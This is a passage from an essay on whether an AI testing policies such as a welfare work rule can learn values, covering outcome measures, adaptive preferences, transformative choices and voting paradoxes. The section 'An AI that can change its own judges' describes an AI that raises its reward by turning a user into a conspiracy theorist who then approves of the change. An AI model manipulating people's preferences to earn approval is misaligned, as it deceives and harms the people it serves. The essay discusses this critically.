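Dewey, Mill and the freed people of Jamaica had to live with the results of what they tried. The AI does not live under the work rule and has no evenings or family life for it to disrupt. Dewey wrote that if foreseeing a result stirred no feelings in us, our thinking would affect our conduct as little as "the mathematical speculations of a disembodied angel". An AI's thinking can affect what it does, because its developers can train it to act on a score. But if the score leaves out humiliation, the AI will not learn of the omission from its own situation. Even an AI with feelings of some kind would not have those of a parent on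 a night shift.

The AI could try to simulate the parent. Popper and Hänni point out that a simulation detailed enough to replace a moral experiment might contain a conscious being, whom the experimenter could wrong as much as a real person. A cruder simulation would avoid this risk, but the AI would learn from it only what people had already written about night shifts.

So the AI would have to rely on what people under the rule told it. Relying on others for moral beliefs makes many philosophers uneasy, but some cases are harmless. Popper and Hänni give the example of asking an animal psychologist whether it is wrong to leave a dog alone at home. You would rely on her knowledge of dogs and could supply the moral principle yourself. The AI could likewise ask parents what night shifts did to their families without having to accept anyone's verdict that the rule was unjust.

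The AI could not always separate description from judgment in what people told it. A mother might say it was humiliating to have to prove every month that she had worked. "Humiliating" both describes how officials treated her and condemns it. If the AI recorded only a 40-minute interview and a request for payslips, it would leave out her judgment that the treatment was wrong. By including that judgment, it would be learning a value from her.

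People can be wrong in such testimony, as the grateful men in the Cambridge-Somerville study may have been. They may also praise a rule because they fear losing their benefits. The AI could promise confidentiality, keep the answers from the office that pays the benefits, and ask both people who had left the programme and people who had stayed. It could give extra weight to people who had lived under both rules and could compare them. The AI could do all this without having lived under either rule.

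Anderson's account of emancipation suggests that interviews are not enough if the AI alone decides what to ask. An AI in 1835 that measured sugar output and surveyed apprentices about their working habits would have learned what the planters wanted to know, but it could have missed the apprentices' main complaint, which was about the terms of the experiment. In the welfare trial, recipients would need the power to add outcomes to measure, dispute the AI's reading of the results and propose other rules, such as a bonus that also rewarded caring for children at home. The AI could then change its scoring based on what people had learned by living under the rule.

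Someone else who lives with the rule, such as a taxpayer who works nights herself, might conclude from the same trial that the bonus was fair and that the complaints were unfair. She and the mother could both be describing their own lives accurately, and further interviews might only make each more certain of her view.

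## Does the choice of outcome measure already decide the answer?

The mother and the taxpayer disagree about how to weigh the results of the trial, and better evidence may not resolve their disagreement. Suppose a society has three people, with incomes of 10, 20 and 70, and the AI knows exactly what each of two policies would do to everyone.

| | Poorest person | Middle person | Richest person |
|---|---|---|---|
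| Now | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Policy A | 10 | 22 | 80 |
| Policy B | 15 | 21 | 70 |

The AI can score the policies in at least four ways. One is to add up the logarithms of people's incomes, which counts a doubling of income as equally good for rich and poor. Another is a majority vote, in which each person picks the policy that pays them more.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
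| Total income | 112 | 106 | A |
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | A |
| Sum of logarithms | 9.78 | 10.00 | B |
| Income of the worst-off person | 10 | 15 | B |

No further trial of A and B can break this tie, because it would only produce the same six incomes. An AI that scored policies by total income might report that its experiments had shown A to be better. But the experiments showed only who would get what, and it was the AI's formula that ranked A above B.

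If the AI tests the measures by using each one for a while and comparing the results, the winner depends on which measure it uses for the comparison. Choosing by total income leads to A, and choosing by the worst-off person's income leads to B. A does better when the results are compared by total income, 112 to 106, but B does better when they are compared by the worst-off person's income, 15 to 10.

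Some comparisons don't depend on the measure. Neither policy scores below the present arrangement on any of the four measures, since nobody loses under A or B. A new experiment might also reveal a third policy that gives the three people 16, 23 and 80, which would beat both A and B on every measure. Experiments can sometimes end a dispute about values by making it unnecessary to choose between measures.

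When no such policy turns up, it helps to know how far apart the two sides are. Economists often use a family of formulas,

$$W = \sum_i \frac{y_i^{\,1-\eta}}{1-\eta},$$

where $y_i$ is person $i$'s income and $\eta$ determines how much extra weight the poor get. At $\eta = 0$ this is total income. At $\eta = 1$ the sum of logarithms replaces it, and as $\eta$ grows, only the worst-off person matters. Policies A and B tie at an $\eta$ of about 0.48. At that value, an extra unit of income counts about 2.5 times as much for someone who has 10 as for someone who has 70. Anyone who thinks it should count for more than that ought to choose B.

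Part of this is factual. Surveys could estimate how much more satisfaction an extra unit of income brings to a poor person than to a rich one. If it brought seven times as much, as the logarithm implies for these two people, B would produce more satisfaction in total. But the AI would then be using total satisfaction as its measure, and someone could still hold that the worst-off should come first however satisfied they are, or that people are entitled to what they earn.

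### When a policy changes the people who judge it

The example assumes that the three people want the same things whichever policy they get. Real people often adjust their wants to what is available, as the two towns in the previous section did with their nurseries. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person has it because of the options open to them, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen warned that people deprived for a long time may report that they are content. An AI that relied on such reports would conclude that they needed little.

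A property system can have this effect too. In 1981 about 1,800 families occupied wasteland outside Buenos Aires, thinking it belonged to the state, but it had thirteen private owners. The provincial government passed a law to buy the land for the families. Eight owners accepted compensation in 1986, and five went to court. *Property Rights and Beliefs* (2004) explains that this resembled a lottery because the families could not have known which plots had owners who would accept, so those who got legal titles and those who didn't were similar to begin with.

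In 2003 researchers asked squatters with and without land titles whether people can succeed on their own and whether money is important for happiness. Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky report in *The Formation of Beliefs* that an index of beliefs favourable to markets was 20 per cent higher among those with titles. The titled squatters' beliefs were broadly comparable to those of the general population of Buenos Aires, although their lives were very different.

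If an AI tested private property by asking people afterwards whether they believed in it, property would therefore have an advantage over other arrangements. The new owners may have correctly noticed that individual effort pays off more for a family that nobody can evict, or they may have adopted beliefs that justified their good luck. The study gives little evidence about which of these happened, and the AI would need to know before it counted their approval as evidence.

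A lottery in India shows that researchers can sometimes tell whether people have corrected a mistake or changed their tastes. Since 1998, the state of West Bengal has reserved the leadership of a randomly chosen third of its village councils for women. In *Powerful Women*, Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2009) asked villagers to judge imaginary leaders from written descriptions and recorded speeches. In each village, half the villagers heard that the leader was a man and half that the leader was a woman, and everything else was the same.

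In villages that had never had a reserved post, men rated the leader as significantly more effective when they thought the leader was a man. In villages with a reserved post, past or present, this gap disappeared. But both men and women still said they disliked having female leaders, and exposure to one did not reduce this dislike and, if anything, increased it among men.

The villagers had apparently learned that women could lead well without coming to want them as leaders. Even so, the new belief seems to have affected how they voted. In 2008, women won 18.5 per cent of unreserved leadership posts in councils where the post had been reserved for women for the previous ten years, compared with 11 per cent in councils where it had never been reserved.

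The change also took time. Villagers rated the first women to hold reserved posts worse than leaders elsewhere, but they did not rate women worse in councils reserved for a second term. An AI that surveyed people after one term would have recorded only their dissatisfaction.

When approval of a policy rises, the AI can check whether people have also corrected a belief that independent evidence shows was false. If they have, their new opinion deserves more weight. This check can't settle cases where people had no facts wrong before or after the change but came to care about different things.

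### Choosing for a person who does not exist yet

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some of the most important choices are of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that a transformative experience teaches you what something is like, which you could not have known beforehand, and changes your core preferences. Paul's main example is having a child.

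Suppose Ana rates a childless life at 6 out of 10 and life as a parent at 4. If she has a child, she will rate life as a parent at 9; otherwise her ratings will stay the same. She should not have a child according to her present ratings, but she should according to the ratings she would have as a parent.

Richard Pettigrew proposes that people in Ana's position should take a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. With a weight of $w$ on her present self and $1-w$ on her future self, having a child is worth

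$$4w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 5w,$$

compared with 6 for staying childless. She should have the child if $w$ is below 0.6. Trials and surveys could tell Ana how likely parents like her are to change their minds, but no observation of parents reveals what $w$ should be. Paul also objects that the method treats Ana's future self as a stranger whose interests she must balance against her own. It assumes, too, that a 9 from Ana the parent means the same as a 9 from Ana now. These are the difficulties that arise in adding up the welfare of three different people, and they now arise within one life.

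Policymakers sometimes ask whether an intervention makes people better off by their own judgment. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that this test has no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy whichever option they chose. They think a broader idea of welfare might still settle some cases. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, point out that transformative experiences limit planning by groups as well as by individuals. For example, a country that ended paid work would be choosing for citizens whose ambitions the decision would change.

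Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little we can know in advance. Someone who has helped to raise a much younger brother knows a lot about being a parent. That is a fair reply to the claim that Ana can't imagine the outcome, but it doesn't determine which of her two sets of ratings she should use.

### An AI that can change its own judges

The problem gets worse if the AI can influence what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If an AI shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more.

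Bob scores the first conspiracy theory at −100 and each later one at +100. An AI that adds up his scores as he gives them gets a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If it plans at least three steps ahead, it will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist who approves of the change.

The AI could let a different version of Bob be the judge, but Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so and find a flaw in each. These are five of them:

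| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The AI may hold people to wishes they have outgrown |
| The person as they would have been without the AI | The AI can't help people to improve on that |
| Every person they could become, all of whom must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

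Judging an outcome by what a person wanted at the start can go wrong. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life if he had it. An AI that served his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. The welfare AI would make the opposite mistake if it judged its rules only by a survey at the end of the year, because it would ignore what people had wanted before the rules changed them.

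Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems welcome. Suppose the AI gives Bob piano lessons, which he hates at first and comes to love. Every score could be the same as before, yet most people would think the AI had done him a favour. The piano lessons gave Bob a skill, while the conspiracy theories gave him false beliefs, and an AI that recorded only his scores could not distinguish the two cases.

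One response is to limit how much an AI may change people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes caps on how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both over a given period and in a single step. The shift is measured against a baseline, such as the influence a human tutor would have had. The caps would slow down the AI that corrupts Bob, which would give people time to object, but they would also slow down the piano teacher. Someone still has to choose the baseline and the size of the caps, so the proposal limits the damage from a bad measure without showing which measure is good.

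### Values that are not outcomes

All the measures so far rank policies by their results, but many people think some ways of treating others are wrong even when the results are good.

Suppose the police could stop a gang from illegally imprisoning three people by framing one innocent man. An AI that counts violated rights as a bad outcome would frame him, because one violation is fewer than three. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that this misunderstands what a right is. On his view, the man's right limits what the police may do to him, whatever they could prevent by ignoring it. If $v$ is the number of people whose rights a policy violates, the two approaches are

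$$\max\,(W - \lambda v) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max\, W \ \text{ subject to } \ v = 0.$$

If the AI is told to weigh a penalty $\lambda$ for violations against gains in $W$, a large enough gain will justify any violation, however large $\lambda$ is, whereas no gain will justify one if the AI is told never to commit violations. The AI can follow either instruction, but running trials under both would not show which one it should have been given, however long the trials lasted.

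Fair procedure raises a similar problem. Suppose two patients have an equal claim to the only available dose of a drug. An official can toss a coin or give it to the patient who is her friend. Either way, one patient gets the drug and the other doesn't, so a measure that counts only final outcomes and treats people alike must score the two methods equally, though the coin toss is plainly fairer. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection in 1967. The AI could respond by counting each patient's chance of getting the drug as an outcome. That works, but only someone who already thought that procedures mattered would make the change, because data on the patients' health gives no reason to.

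John Stuart Mill thought that rights deserve protection because people are better off in a society that protects them. If he was right, an AI could test which rights do the most good, for example by comparing courts that give defendants more or less time to speak. But someone who thinks defendants have a right to be heard even if hearings don't make verdicts more accurate will not accept that comparison as a test of the right.

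Even Dewey, who had high hopes for experiment, did not define the right as whatever promotes the good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that judgments about what is good draw on people's considered desires, while judgments about what is right draw on the socially recognised demands that people make on one another. Neither kind of evidence automatically overrides the other. If people complained that nobody had asked them, an AI that followed Dewey would have to treat the complaint as a claim that needs an answer, rather than as a low satisfaction score.

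### How thermometers improved without a standard

People once had a similar problem with temperature, and they solved it. Early thermometers used different liquids. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, shows how three of these thermometers disagreed even though they all read 0 at one fixed point and 100 at the other.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
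|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |

To find out which thermometer liquid was right, scientists needed to know how evenly each one expanded as it got hotter, but measuring that required a thermometer they could already trust. They got around this circularity through what Chang calls epistemic iteration, in which people use an imperfect system of knowledge to build a better one.

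Fahrenheit, for example, wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel he mixed them in affected the result. The vessel should have started at the temperature of the mixture, which was what he was trying to find. Chang's suggestion is to guess, mix the liquids, reset the vessel to the temperature measured, and repeat. Suppose the liquids alone would settle at 25 degrees, and the vessel accounts for a fifth of the final temperature. If the vessel starts at $x$ degrees, the mixture will reach

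$$0.8 \times 25 + 0.2x = 20 + 0.2x.$$

A first guess of 50 gives 30, 26, 25.2 and 25.04 in successive rounds, and a first guess of 100 gives 40, 28, 25.6 and 25.12. A bad first guess makes little difference after a few rounds, because each round removes four-fifths of the remaining error.

Iteration can refine the original system or correct it. According to NYU's notes, Chang compares this to his scratched glasses, through which he could still see the scratches. People first judged heat by touch, used touch to check the earliest instruments, and later trusted the instruments when touch disagreed. Chang judges progress by qualities that scientists generally value, such as accuracy, simplicity and the power to predict, and does not claim that we can measure how close such a process has come to the truth.

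An AI could improve many social measures in this way. It might start with income as a measure of poverty, notice that two families with the same income live very differently when one has a disabled child, and use that finding to build a better measure. The new measure would still be based largely on the old one, which is not a problem.

It is harder to say what could serve as an independent check in ethics. In the nineteenth century the physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without a trusted standard. He reasoned that thermometers of the same type should at least give the same readings, and he rejected types that did not. The AI could test its surveys the same way. If families preferred the work rule when asked about money first but the flat rule when asked about children first, the survey would be a poor instrument. But total income and the income of the worst-off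 person both pass this test, even though they rank the policies differently. Everyone who adds up policy A's incomes gets 112, and everyone who looks for the lowest finds 10.

Fahrenheit's method worked because the mixture had a temperature that his guesses did not affect. The nearest equivalent for the AI is probably how people react to living under a policy. A mother who resents the work rule will not stop resenting it because the AI has changed its formula. But her reactions are less independent than the mixture's temperature, since the policy and the AI can both change what she cares about.

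Suppose a society that gives income more than half the weight in its measure adopts policies that make people care even more about income, while a society that gives it less than half adopts policies that make people care less. After enough rounds, the first society cares only about income, the second doesn't care about it at all, and both are satisfied and have stopped revising.

If societies that began with different measures tried one another's arrangements and gradually moved towards the same weights, their convergence would resemble that of Fahrenheit's guesses. It would be fairly good evidence that they were learning something, but not proof, because they might all share a prejudice. If they never agreed, the AI could not infer that one of them was wrong. Chang expects that a single tradition can develop in several reasonable directions. Such disagreement is harmless when two laboratories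 prefer different thermometers, but it is a problem for the three people in the example because they can have only one tax policy.

### Stating the values openly

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova thinks research on well-being can be objective even though values are built into it. She calls its findings "mixed claims", meaning claims that one thing causes or is correlated with another, where at least one of the terms depends on a value judgment. "The work rule raised children's well-being" is an example. Whether the rule changed the children's lives is a factual matter, but calling the change a rise in well-being requires a view about what is good for a child.

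Alexandrova thinks scientists should keep such claims, because a science of well-being without them would not be about well-being. But researchers may fail to notice the values in their measures, or impose them on people who reject them. She therefore proposes that researchers state those assumptions openly, find out whether they are controversial, and consult the people the research affects.

The AI could report the conditions under which each policy is better, instead of announcing that A is better. It could say that A is better if an extra unit of income counts less than about 2.5 times as much for the poorest person as for the richest, and that B is better otherwise. If everyone in a public debate put the figure between 4 and 10, they could all support B without agreeing on the figure. The report would also make it obvious that scoring by total income is a value judgment, because it counts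 everyone's extra income equally and so sets the figure at 1. People can easily miss this when an official only announces which policy produced the most income.

Open debate can also improve the measure. If the AI proposed to judge children's well-being by their test scores, parents might object that a frightened child can do well in tests, and the AI could then measure fear as well. Most people on both sides would probably accept the change, because they already cared whether children were frightened but had not thought to measure it.

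The method has less to offer when people understand one another and still disagree. If the figures in the debate ranged from 1 to 10, people could learn from the AI's report exactly what they disagreed about, but it wouldn't bring them closer together. The AI would also have a good deal of power over the debate. A welfare measure can easily rest on fifty assumptions, and few people will read past the first five, so the order in which the AI lists them would affect which ones get challenged.

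### Letting people choose the values

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a cleaner division of labour called futarchy, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare. Speculators would then bet on how high the measure would be if the government adopted a policy, and how high if it did not. Bets on the option not taken would be called off. The policy would become law if the betting prices clearly implied that it would raise the measure. An AI could do the speculators' job by running trials, without ever having to decide what was good.

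Democratic AI, which trained a system to win votes in an investment game, gives people an even larger role, because their votes are the measure. Koster and colleagues chose this objective to avoid building AI researchers' preferences into the system. That is a good reason, but a majority vote also has values built into it. In the three-person example, when policy B is replaced by A, the poorest person loses 5, the middle person gains 1 and the richest gains 10. In a majority vote, the middle person's gain of 1 counts as much as the poorest person's loss of 5. If a change of policy had required unanimity, neither A nor B could have replaced the other.

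With more than two options, majority preferences may be inconsistent. Suppose the AI discovers policy C, which gives the three people 12, 23 and 60.

| Vote | Who votes for the winner | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | Middle and richest | A |
| B against C | Poorest and richest | B |
| C against A | Poorest and middle | C |

Each policy loses to one of the others, so the order of voting decides the result. If the society votes on A and B first and then puts the winner against C, it gets C. If it starts with B and C, it gets A, and if it starts with C and A, it gets B.

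Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. With three or more options, no rule that turns people's rankings into one ranking for society can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent ranking whatever people's own rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
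- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem does not show that voting is pointless or that all voting rules are equally bad. Cycles arise only when people disagree in a particular pattern, and many real disputes don't have it. The theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so the AI could avoid it by also using information about how much each person gains or loses. But to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, it would need something like the figure of 2.5, which the three people disagreed about at the start.

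Votes are also an unreliable guide to what people value, because people can have reasons to vote against their preferences. Tacchetti and colleagues note that voting systems based on rankings can't rule this out without some other serious defect, such as a dictator or a restricted choice. Suppose the society votes on A and B first and then puts the winner against C. The richest person likes A best and C least. If she votes honestly, A beats B but loses to C, and she gets 60. If she votes for B in the first round, B wins both rounds, and she gets 70. An AI that learned values from the first round would then infer that she preferred B to A.

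Someone also has to decide who votes and on what. The children whose parents work nights have no vote on the work rule. The same three people might also choose differently depending on the question. In a vote between A and B, the middle person would vote for A to get the extra unit of income. But if the question were whether the poorest person's income should come first, the middle person might vote yes, because they can imagine becoming poor, and that answer would lead to B.

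Dewey's work suggests a deeper problem with asking people for their values first and testing the means afterwards, which is that people may change their goals when they learn what reaching them involves. A woman on her way to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log she can find is narrow, her balance is poor, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the far side. She decides she doesn't want to go to the lake after all. If she had told an AI beforehand that her goal was to reach the lake, and it had looked for the best way across, it would have sent her over the log.

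Voters can be in the same position. Suppose they give employment a large weight in the national measure, and the AI finds that the easiest way to raise employment is to have parents work night shifts. The measure goes up, so the policy counts as a success. Many of those voters would have given employment less weight if they had known that more parents would end up working at night.

Hanson's representatives could and should change the measure after seeing the results. But people would then be working out what they value partly from the tests, rather than supplying their values beforehand, and they would depend on the AI for information about the policies' downsides.

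### Which circles are vicious?

A measure is not flawed just because people used their existing values to choose it. Every inquiry starts from something, as the measurement of temperature started from the sense of touch. This circularity becomes a problem when no possible result could count against the measure.

An AI is in a vicious circle if it picks A for its higher total income and then cites that total as evidence that it was right to measure income. It is also in one if it gives squatters land titles and treats their later approval of property as confirmation, when it would just as readily have accepted untitled squatters' approval of the opposite policy. The AI could escape the second circle by looking for evidence not produced by the titles, such as whether the squatters' new beliefs about effort and success were true.

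If an AI starts by measuring income and changes its measure after families tell it about their lost evenings, its first choice of measure has not decided the answer. The families could have said that the money was worth the lost time. The AI must assume that what parents want for their families matters, or their answer would give it no reason to change. On Dewey's view, it can question that assumption later, much as people revise ordinary beliefs.

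The same AI could still slip back into the vicious kind. If it decided which complaints to take seriously by how much income each complainant had lost, it would ignore a mother who had gained $1,000 but lost her evenings. People therefore have to be able to challenge the rule for admitting complaints too, including people who are better off by the current measure.

Even an honest process may not lead people to agree on one measure. After years of trials and argument, the poorest of the three people might still favour the sum of logarithms and the richest might still favour total income, even if both had changed their minds about many other things and neither was ignoring any evidence. They would have to choose a single policy, and they could not do so from the six incomes in the table alone.
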